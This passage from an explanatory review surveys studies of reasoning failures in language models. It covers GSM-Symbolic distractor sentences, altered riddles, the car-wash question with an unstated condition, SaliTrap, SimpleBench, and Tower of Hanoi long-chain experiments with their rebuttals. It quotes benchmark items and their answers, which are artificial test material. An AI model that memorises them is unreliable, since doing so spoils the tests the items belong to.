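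Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, had the full set of questions and confirmed that the numbers in the new versions tend to be larger. They also reran 20 of the smaller models, using a method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and found a significant change in eight. Accounting for the size of the numbers removed the effect in four of the eight. For two of the remaining models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except learned patterns. Mirzadeh and colleagues have since conceded that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they stand by their own test, which treats a model's score on the 100 original questions as exact.

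These objections don't apply to the second half of *GSM-Symbolic*, which tested problems with an added sentence that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Across the whole set, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview and from 80.7% to 18% for Phi-3-mini. The ICLR Blogposts analysis found these drops significant for every model.

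*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so the new study used Claude to write 945 extra sentences and GPT-5.5 to judge whether each was irrelevant. Only 117 passed, including one about a bulk discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a story where the customer buys fewer. One of the rejected sentences said that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change the total. The models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original study when all 945 sentences were used, but it fell by only zero to two points with the 117 that passed, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

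On this account, the models' answers were reasonable guesses, since someone who mentions that five kiwis were small may want them left out. This explanation is plausible for the basketball sentence but less so for the kiwis, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi. The filter also introduces a bias, because other models can probably ignore a sentence that one model classifies as clearly irrelevant. The 117 questions may therefore be the easy ones. Having people answer the rejected questions would be a better check than having a second model judge them.

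Malek and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to generated word problems. The sentences describe people who have nothing to do with the question, for example by saying that someone enjoys sharing food. With four such people in the story, adding 60 of these sentences cut DeepSeek-R1's chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts from 65% to 25%. These sentences can't be hints, so a charitable guess about what the asker meant can't explain the drop. They also make the text much longer, so the drop may reflect trouble with long texts as well as with irrelevance.

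### Recall, habit or a guess about the asker

The most direct evidence that models recall answers comes from the riddle experiment. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model's continuation matched the original more closely by one standard deviation, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower.

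But a model that knows the original riddle doesn't always make this mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, yet one solved 86% of the altered riddles and the other 35%. Recall also can't explain why models failed the Alice problem in 2024, when the question was new.

A model may instead have picked up a more general habit. Most questions that sound like riddles have a trick, so a model trained on them will tend to look for one even in a riddle it has never seen. Similarly, school arithmetic stories seldom mention a number that the solution doesn't use, so a model will tend to use every number it is given. Fascendini and colleagues argue that calling this sensible statistics instead of a failure makes no difference, because the model still isn't checking what the question requires. That describes the error fairly, but its cause matters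 for predicting how long it will last. If the error comes from the mix of questions in training, developers can change the mix. The Llama experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would easily fix the error, since training on the Alice problem didn't carry over to a closely related one. But the experiment involved one small model and a very narrow set of examples.

The third possibility is that the model treats the altered wording as a mistake. A person who hears the cowboy riddle with "Monday" at the end might assume that the speaker has misremembered it and answer the version they know. A careful person would usually mention the discrepancy, though, and Malek and colleagues found solutions that repeated the original's answer with no sign that the model had noticed the change. Telling the model that the wording is exact could separate the explanations, because it should help much more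 if the model is assuming a mistake than if it is recalling the original answer. The ICLR Blogposts article proposed something similar for the kiwi questions, a warning that some of the information might be irrelevant.

None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. The newest they include are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and of these only Gemini handled the altered riddles about as well as people did. The best later models got nearly everything right on *Humanity's First Exam*, which includes sets of variants on the same question, and this is indirect evidence that later models handle rewording better. Nobody in these studies ran the altered riddles with reasoning switched on, which is how people use the strongest models for difficult work.

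## Questions with an unstated condition

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four recommended walking, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk*. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question doesn't state that condition, so the reader has to supply it.

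A few days later, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported a larger trial for Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven of the 53 chose driving on the first attempt, but only five did so in all ten further attempts: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Google models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models were never right.

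Most wrong answers mentioned the short distance, the fuel saved or the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home. Some right answers were reasoned no better. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. In the next ten attempts it made the same argument but concluded that the owner should walk.

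In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the scientist Chris Hay said that the models that failed were typically small or had reasoning switched off. Wunderlich's results fit this only partly. Grok 4.1 answered correctly eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Sonar Reasoning Pro never answered correctly, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, always did.

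### How much the distance counts

Li and colleagues wanted to know how a model weighs the distance against the unstated condition. They used seven models that anyone can download, because with these they could read off the exact probability of each possible next word. They gave a model the question, started its reply with "Final:" and calculated

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE).

A score of zero means that the two answers are equally likely. A positive score means that walking is more likely, and a score of 2.2 means that it is about nine times as likely as driving. The models answered without writing any reasoning steps first, so the scores describe their immediate response and may not match their answers after reasoning.

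With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models favored walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, and a score of 13.8 means walking is about a million times as likely as driving. Only GPT-OSS-120B favored driving, with an average of −2.4. The results were much the same for a trip to fill the tank and a trip to replace a flat tire, though the flat tire question is a poor test because a sensible person might refuse to drive on one.

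They then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and did the same for a trip to buy coffee. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For the car wash, driving is right at every distance, so if the condition determined the answer, the score would stay below zero and would not change with distance.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Coffee: first distance favoring driving | Car wash: first distance favoring driving |
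|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

In all seven models, the car wash score fell with distance much as the coffee score did, but it was lower by a roughly constant amount, which averaged between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. The condition therefore shifted every model toward driving, but in six of them the shift was too small to outweigh a short distance. Qwen3-32B still favored walking to a car wash a kilometer away.

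GPT-OSS-120B got the answer right because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop ten meters away. Li and colleagues conclude that it processes the question in the same way as the other models. That is plausible, but a falling curve isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who knew the car had to come along might still feel surer about driving ten kilometers than ten meters. The evidence is stronger for the six models whose scores crossed zero, because their answers changed when only the distance had changed.

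The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the question. Changing the distance, for example to 100 kilometers, moved every model toward driving. Changing the goal, for example from washing the car to buying a coffee, had smaller effects, and their direction varied between models. This suggests the distance influenced the answers more than the purpose of the trip did. But the size of the gap depended heavily on the replacement words, and a jump to 100 kilometers is a much more drastic edit than a vaguer phrase for the errand, so Li and colleagues treat the result as qualitative and rely on the distance curves.

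### Telling a reason from a habit

A model that always recommends driving will get the car wash question right. To catch this, a tester can ask a second question in which the unstated condition no longer applies, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 such pairs covering many kinds of everyday decisions. The questions in each pair differ by a word or two. For example, in one pair, one question is about moving a couch and the other is about moving a lamp.

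They tested ten models in July 2026, asking each question seven times. Their main measure, selectivity, is the share of answers that respect the condition when it applies minus the share that respect it when it doesn't. A model that always says "drive" scores zero. In sixteen of the pairs, as in the car wash question, some object has to be at the destination.

| | Respected the condition when it applied | Same, object must be at the destination | Acted on the condition when it was absent |
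|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 96% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 100% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 28% | 39% |
| Trained human raters | 96% | – | 10% |

All ten models wrongly assumed a condition more often than they missed one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but it assumed one in 18% of its answers to the versions that had none. It would have received full marks on a test made up only of questions like the car wash one. The remaining failures to notice a condition were concentrated in the questions about objects. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on the car, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The researchers ran the models at their providers' default reasoning settings and did not test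 whether more reasoning would help.

### What people say, and whether the question is fair

Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, ask 10,000 people the car wash question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. Over ten attempts each, seven of the 53 models chose driving more often than people did, and GPT-5 chose it about as often.

With so many respondents, the sampling error is less than one percentage point. The makeup of the sample is a bigger source of uncertainty. Wunderlich names Rapidata's platform but doesn't explain how it recruited people, where they lived or how well they read English. Wunderlich also describes them as having two buttons and no time to think, so some of the 28.5% who chose walking were probably careless. But carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if every attentive person chose driving, 57% of the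 respondents would have had to pick at random to produce this result.

The raters in the CORE-100 study, who had training and written instructions, respected the condition in 96% of their answers. But they answered different questions, and the figure is inflated because the researchers kept only those on which at least four of five raters agreed. Adults probably notice most conditions of this kind when they are paying attention, but often miss them when they answer in a hurry.

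Some defenders of the models blamed the question. People seldom ask whether to walk or drive unless both would work, so a listener might suppose that the car is already at the car wash, or that the owner only wants to look at the prices. The CORE-100 study gives this objection a little support. Its list of candidate questions that failed human raters' checks includes the label that Li and colleagues had used for a car wash question in an earlier set. They don't say why the question failed, and it may have been a different version.

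Ambiguity may explain some of the human answers, but it doesn't explain the models' answers well. A model that had assumed the car was already there could have said so when giving its reason, but the reasons were typically about distance and fuel. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) also followed up on wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by asking how the car would get washed if the owner walked. The model corrected itself in 19 of 20 trials. The follow-up was a leading question, but a model that had interpreted the original question differently could easily have said so.

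### Salience bias

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call the tendency behind such answers salience bias. Conspicuous details, especially numbers, lead the model to compare and calculate, and it overlooks something the task requires. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 questions, each asking for help with an impossible plan and including about six irrelevant numbers. Some plans use a tool that can't do the job, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. Others involve an unsuitable place, an impossible order of events (buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain) or a substitute nobody would accept, such as a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model must point out the problem and decline to work out the plan.

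Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Scores were lower on questions that contained more numbers.

These rates can't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected the questions for difficulty. They tried each draft on one of four strong models, kept the drafts that the model failed, and rewrote the ones it passed to hide the problem better. The four included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the two top scorers, so their scores are low partly because of this selection. The grading was also strict, since a model failed if it started calculating before it noticed the problem, even if it later pointed the problem out.

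Models often noticed the problem and made the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of its answers. Wu and colleagues calculate that it complied 86.2% of the time after noticing, but they exclude answers in which it noticed immediately and refused. Including those answers lowers the rate to about 56%.

They then took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the impossible fact without the surrounding plan. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. The researchers conclude that the models have the relevant common sense but the framing of the task suppresses it. This is almost certain for these cases, since the models had already mentioned the problem the first time. The experiment left out answers that never mentioned the problem, so the conclusion is less certain for those.

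### Naming the goal first

Jo's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested whether a model that always fails the car wash question can answer it correctly without new facts. In the question, the car wash was 100 meters away, and the experiment ran each version of the instructions 20 times.

| Instructions | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 30% |
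| Adviser, plus set out the situation, task, action and result in that order | 85% |
| Adviser, plus both | 95% |

In the version that scored 85%, the line for "task" was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, "drive" naturally follows, much as spelling out a word makes its letters easier to count.

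The follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), used a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same ten lines of instructions, the model was right in all 100 trials. Jo then tested the four-step method inside the instructions of a job-interview coaching product, which ran to more than 60 lines. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

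The longer instructions also told the model to lead with specifics, which encouraged it to answer before reasoning. In a separate trial of the product, the reply began "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. Jo attributes the errors to answering before reasoning. That fits this reply, but the experiment didn't test the long instructions without the line about leading with specifics, so their length may have caused some of the errors. It also didn't test the question on its own, so Sonnet 4.6 might have done well without any instructions.

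Sonnet 4.5 evidently had the knowledge that a car has to be at a car wash to be washed, and could draw the right conclusion from it. Its score of 0% on the plain question therefore didn't show that it lacked the ability, though the score did accurately reflect what a user asking that question would get. With Sonnet 4.6, a reminder that worked perfectly in a short test did little in a real product, so this kind of ability can be hard to rely on even when there is a known way to bring it out.

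Reminders can also make a model act on conditions that don't apply. Neither Jo's study nor SaliTrap could detect this, because Jo never asked a version in which walking was right and every SaliTrap question contains an impossible plan. Li and colleagues could, because they tried three general instructions on their pairs with four models. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity, of four percentage points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it act on absent conditions about five percentage points more often. These models had less room to improve than Sonnet 4.5 did on the car wash, since they already took account of most of the conditions that applied.

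### SimpleBench and the models of late 2026

The car wash is a single question, so a larger and older test gives a better idea of progress. SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and trick wording. Each has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. The testers ask a model each question five times and average the results. In their standard instructions, they ask for "the most realistic answer", a useful hint that the car wash question lacks.

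OpenAI's o1-preview had the best SimpleBench score in 2024, 41.7%, according to the benchmark's paper, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by November 2025. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 81.9%, as Doroshenko recorded in a newsletter that tracks benchmark results. By September 8, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to the browser company Tabbit's copy of the leaderboard.

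Both scores are above the human baseline of 83.7%, but that baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, its margin of error is at least five points either way, so the best models are about level with these nine people. An early version of the website by the benchmark's creator, Philip of AI Explained, put human scores at 90% or more.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the car wash question on the strongest models of autumn 2026. In the July tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every question of this type right, while GPT-5.4 got fewer than half. The newer models' scores on SimpleBench and on Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions about things like mugs suggest that they would rarely get it wrong. But a correct answer to the famous version would now show very little about a model's reasoning. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist in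 the IBM article, said that models now answered the question correctly because they had learned it from Reddit. The gift card version would be a better test, since a model that had only memorized "drive" would get it wrong.

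## Long chains of easy steps

The car wash question takes only a step or two once the reader supplies the missing condition. Other puzzles state every rule, and each step is easy, but the solver has to take hundreds or thousands of steps without a mistake. In 2025, reasoning models often explained how to solve such a puzzle and then failed to carry out the solution. Researchers disagree about whether this is a failure of reasoning or something closer to a clerical error.

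### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known example has three pegs and N disks, stacked on the first peg from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can move to the third peg only when nothing lies on top of it and the third peg is empty, so at that moment the N − 1 smaller disks must all be on the second peg. Getting them there is the same puzzle with one disk fewer. The solver then moves the largest disk once and brings the smaller ones over on top of it, which is the smaller puzzle again. If T(N) is the smallest number of moves for N disks, then

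T(N) = 2 × T(N − 1) + 1.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 2^N − 1 moves to solve with N disks. Three disks need seven moves, seven need 127, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575. The procedure fits into a few lines of code.

A long solution requires a very low error rate per move. If a solver makes each move correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it makes n correct moves in a row with probability pⁿ. A solver with 99% accuracy per move completes the 127 moves for seven disks about 28% of the time, but the 1,023 moves for ten disks only about once in 29,000 attempts. With 99.9% accuracy, it completes the 1,023 moves about 36% of the time.

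Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved this formula for the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy therefore makes the manageable task ten times as long, so forecasters who track the length of tasks can see rapid progress while scores on short questions barely move.

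Language models are more likely to make mistakes on some steps than on others, and not every mistake makes the final answer wrong. The formula leaves out both facts, which help explain why the models fail.

### Apple's experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested what happens to reasoning models when a puzzle grows but its rules stay the same. The researchers worked at Apple. They published the paper in June 2025 and revised it that November. They used four puzzles:

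- the Tower of Hanoi;
- Checkers Jumping, in which N red and N blue checkers on a single row swap sides by sliding and jumping, in at least (N + 1)² − 1 moves;
- River Crossing, in which N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too;
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Most comparisons were between reasoning models and similar models without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 was compared with DeepSeek-V3. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked the list of moves. A solution passed if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

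On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models, and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

Shojaee and colleagues found two other results more surprising than the collapse. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, even though most were far from their token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. When Shojaee's team put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi into the instructions, so that the model only had to follow it, the collapse still came at about the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalize beyond a certain level of complexity.

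The number of moves alone did not determine where a model failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web.

### Objections and replies

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published the best-known response, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that the experiment had measured the limits of the test. Lawsen acknowledges that Claude Opus did most of the writing.

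One objection is that the models failed because the answers were too long. Lawsen estimates that each move takes ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not a 13-disk one. An earlier version of his estimate assumed that models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, just where the models began to fail. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. With the corrected figure, a full answer for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, so the hard limit can't explain the collapse. Lawsen's remaining explanation is that models stop before they reach the limit, and he cites an answer that broke off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

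Shojaee and colleagues replied that the lists go wrong long before they end. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within the first 100 of 1,023. This is a good reply, because a model that merely cut its answer short would leave a list that was correct up to where it stopped. The revised paper also drops puzzles with more than 12 disks.

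Lawsen was right about River Crossing. Apple had used a three-seat boat for the larger puzzles, which makes them impossible to solve with six or more pairs, yet the original paper counted failures on them against the models. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and the researchers point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved. The remaining results still support the claim that the models did badly on River Crossing, but they provide much less evidence about how performance changed with puzzle size.

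Lawsen also asked several models for a program instead of a list of moves. The puzzle had 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote a correct Lua function with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable percentage. Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They compared their own test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the students can work it out.

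Both sides can be right. A model that writes a correct program but lists the wrong moves can produce the general procedure, perhaps from memory, but can't reliably carry it out in text. Apple's finding that supplying the procedure didn't help supports this reading. If the models already had a workable procedure and were making mistakes in following it, giving it to them again wouldn't help. The researchers considered this possibility and repeated the test on Checkers Jumping, whose solution is less famous. Supplying the procedure didn't help there either, which suggests that execution was the obstacle in both puzzles.

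### The replication

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each setting. To keep output limits from affecting the Hanoi results, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had just reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Ten attempts per setting are too few to locate the threshold precisely, but enough to show that the length of the answers was not the whole problem.

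The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. The pair started to struggle at four disks. They seldom made an illegal move, but they often went back and forth between the same positions.

The results for River Crossing were very different. When the researchers used only puzzles that have a solution, the model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of crossings are safe.

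The large puzzle is long but easy. One pair can ferry each of the other pairs across in turn, rowing back by themselves between trips. No actor is ever without their own agent, so no crossing can break the rule about other people's agents. This takes 99 trips over and 98 back, or 197 crossings. So a model that could list about 200 correct crossings failed a Hanoi puzzle of 255 moves, which isn't much longer. The crossings repeat one pattern with new names, whereas each Hanoi move depends on where all the disks are, so the solver has to track a changing position.

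### Why the moves go wrong

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then named one word at a time. The model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. Most of the models they tested got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

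The error rate also rose as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. To find out why, the researchers edited the models' earlier answers to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more wrong totals there were, the more mistakes a model made at turn 100. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse after a history with errors. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained to continue text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did not have this problem, possibly because they work out each turn afresh.

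Sinha and colleagues then gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, got past about six words. Reasoning models did far better. The last column below shows the constant error rate that would produce each result under the simple formula.

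| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These models are from 2025, and addition is an easy test because a solver can add the numbers in any order. But the results make it hard to argue that reasoning models in general break down after about a hundred steps. GPT-5 came out only two months after Apple's paper and managed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

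A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results either. A first mistake around move 40 would suggest that the model gets about one move in 40 wrong. At that rate, it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. Something besides the number of moves made the larger puzzles harder.

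Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different formula for long, repetitive tasks, a class that includes the Tower of Hanoi. At each step, a model has to pick out a few relevant tokens from a long text full of similar ones. Each irrelevant token adds a tiny error. Because the tokens are alike, their errors tend to push in the same direction, and the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. The formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

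accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with a constant error rate, with both set to give 50% accuracy at a length of 100.

| Length of task | Constant error rate | Accumulating error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then falls quickly as tasks get longer. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is doing the same thing throughout. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the results well, deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. The formula does not explain why models write less reasoning near the collapse, which remains the most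 puzzling of Apple's findings.

Apple's researchers tested one version of the error explanation. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so a longer list is more likely to contain a mistake made by chance. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token, it did no better, and it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, down from 18%. This rules out random picking as the main cause, but not accumulated error, which can make a wrong token the most likely one.

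### A million moves

If a model makes mistakes because the text it is working from is long and contains earlier errors, giving it a new, short prompt for each move should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. Each request contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model had to return one move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next request.

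The researchers first measured the error rate on single moves, which stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew, unlike in Apple's experiment. The models and instructions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that larger puzzles are harder mainly because the model must keep track of the position over a long text.

An error rate of about one in 1,000 would still ruin a million-move solution, so the software put every move to a vote. It kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

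1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.999, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right, and a lead of three votes gives about 99.9%. The researchers required a lead of three. They also threw out answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because those were wrong more often. The system completed the puzzle without error.

Voting works only if the attempts don't all make the same mistake. They mostly didn't, although the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds. Voting on whole solutions would have been useless, since long lists with mistakes in them almost never match. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote on the final total barely increased the number of steps a model could manage.

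The result shows that language models can get through a long chain of dependent steps. It is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because people supplied the strategy, divided the task and wrote the software that kept track of the position. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also divided the puzzle into short requests, but they reused, with minor changes, Apple's standard instructions, which contained no strategy, and they took no votes. That may be why their model still failed at eight disks.

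### Running a program instead

For most practical purposes, a model can avoid the problem by writing a program and running it. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without tools for running code on 44 kinds of generated problem, including the Tower of Hanoi, and left out any problem whose answer would exceed a model's output limit. Removing the tools reduced overall accuracy by 17% for GPT-5 and by 44% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

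Stronger models still have this difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles. Much like earlier work, it attributes collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to small errors that compound until the model loses track of the position. The clearest figures for later models come from a different task, in Koplow, Galanti and Poggio's *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both at high reasoning effort.

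In this task, a hidden rule turns a row of zeros and ones into a single output. The rule is a list of terms, each of which is active if its own switch is on and three particular digits are all 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms are active. The model is given the terms already discovered and 32 new examples, and has to find the next term. It must check the known terms against each example, correct the output for the active ones, and then work out which three of 12 digits explain the corrected outputs. With 127 known terms, about half of them switched on in any example, this takes roughly 2,000 small checks. A random guess would be right one time in 220.

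| | 15 known terms | 127 known terms | 255 known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | 10 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 44 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 6 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, running code | 10 of 10 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors caused the four missing attempts in the second row. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. The researchers did not test people, who would surely also make mistakes in 2,000 checks.

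A follow-up experiment tested whether two small Qwen3 models could carry out a procedure they already had. After a model had solved one stage by running a program, the researchers left the program in view, gave the model the next stage and told it that it could no longer run code. Accuracy fell to 0.4% or less, about the level of guessing, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help. The models Apple tested had shown the same weakness when they were given a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi.

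Shojaee and colleagues had asked how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. On this task, at least, the models that failed almost every long problem when working through the steps themselves wrote code that solved nearly all of them.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, treats Apple's findings as damaging but concedes that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He argues that AGI should still do better, by combining human adaptability with a computer's reliability. A model that writes and runs its own code provides much of that combination on tasks that can be turned into a program. Definitions of AGI based on paid work should count results obtained with code, while those based on mental abilities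 should count results obtained without it.

Many long tasks can't be turned into a program so neatly. Sinha and colleagues make this point about reasoning that involves judgment, where the model must do at least some of the steps itself. Errors can still build up there, although a worker can often notice a mistake and go back. Apple's test did not allow that once the model had given its answer.

### A network that fails the easiest boards

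Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, built a network that plays the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The network fails most often on short puzzles, although it should fail least often on them if errors compound with each step.

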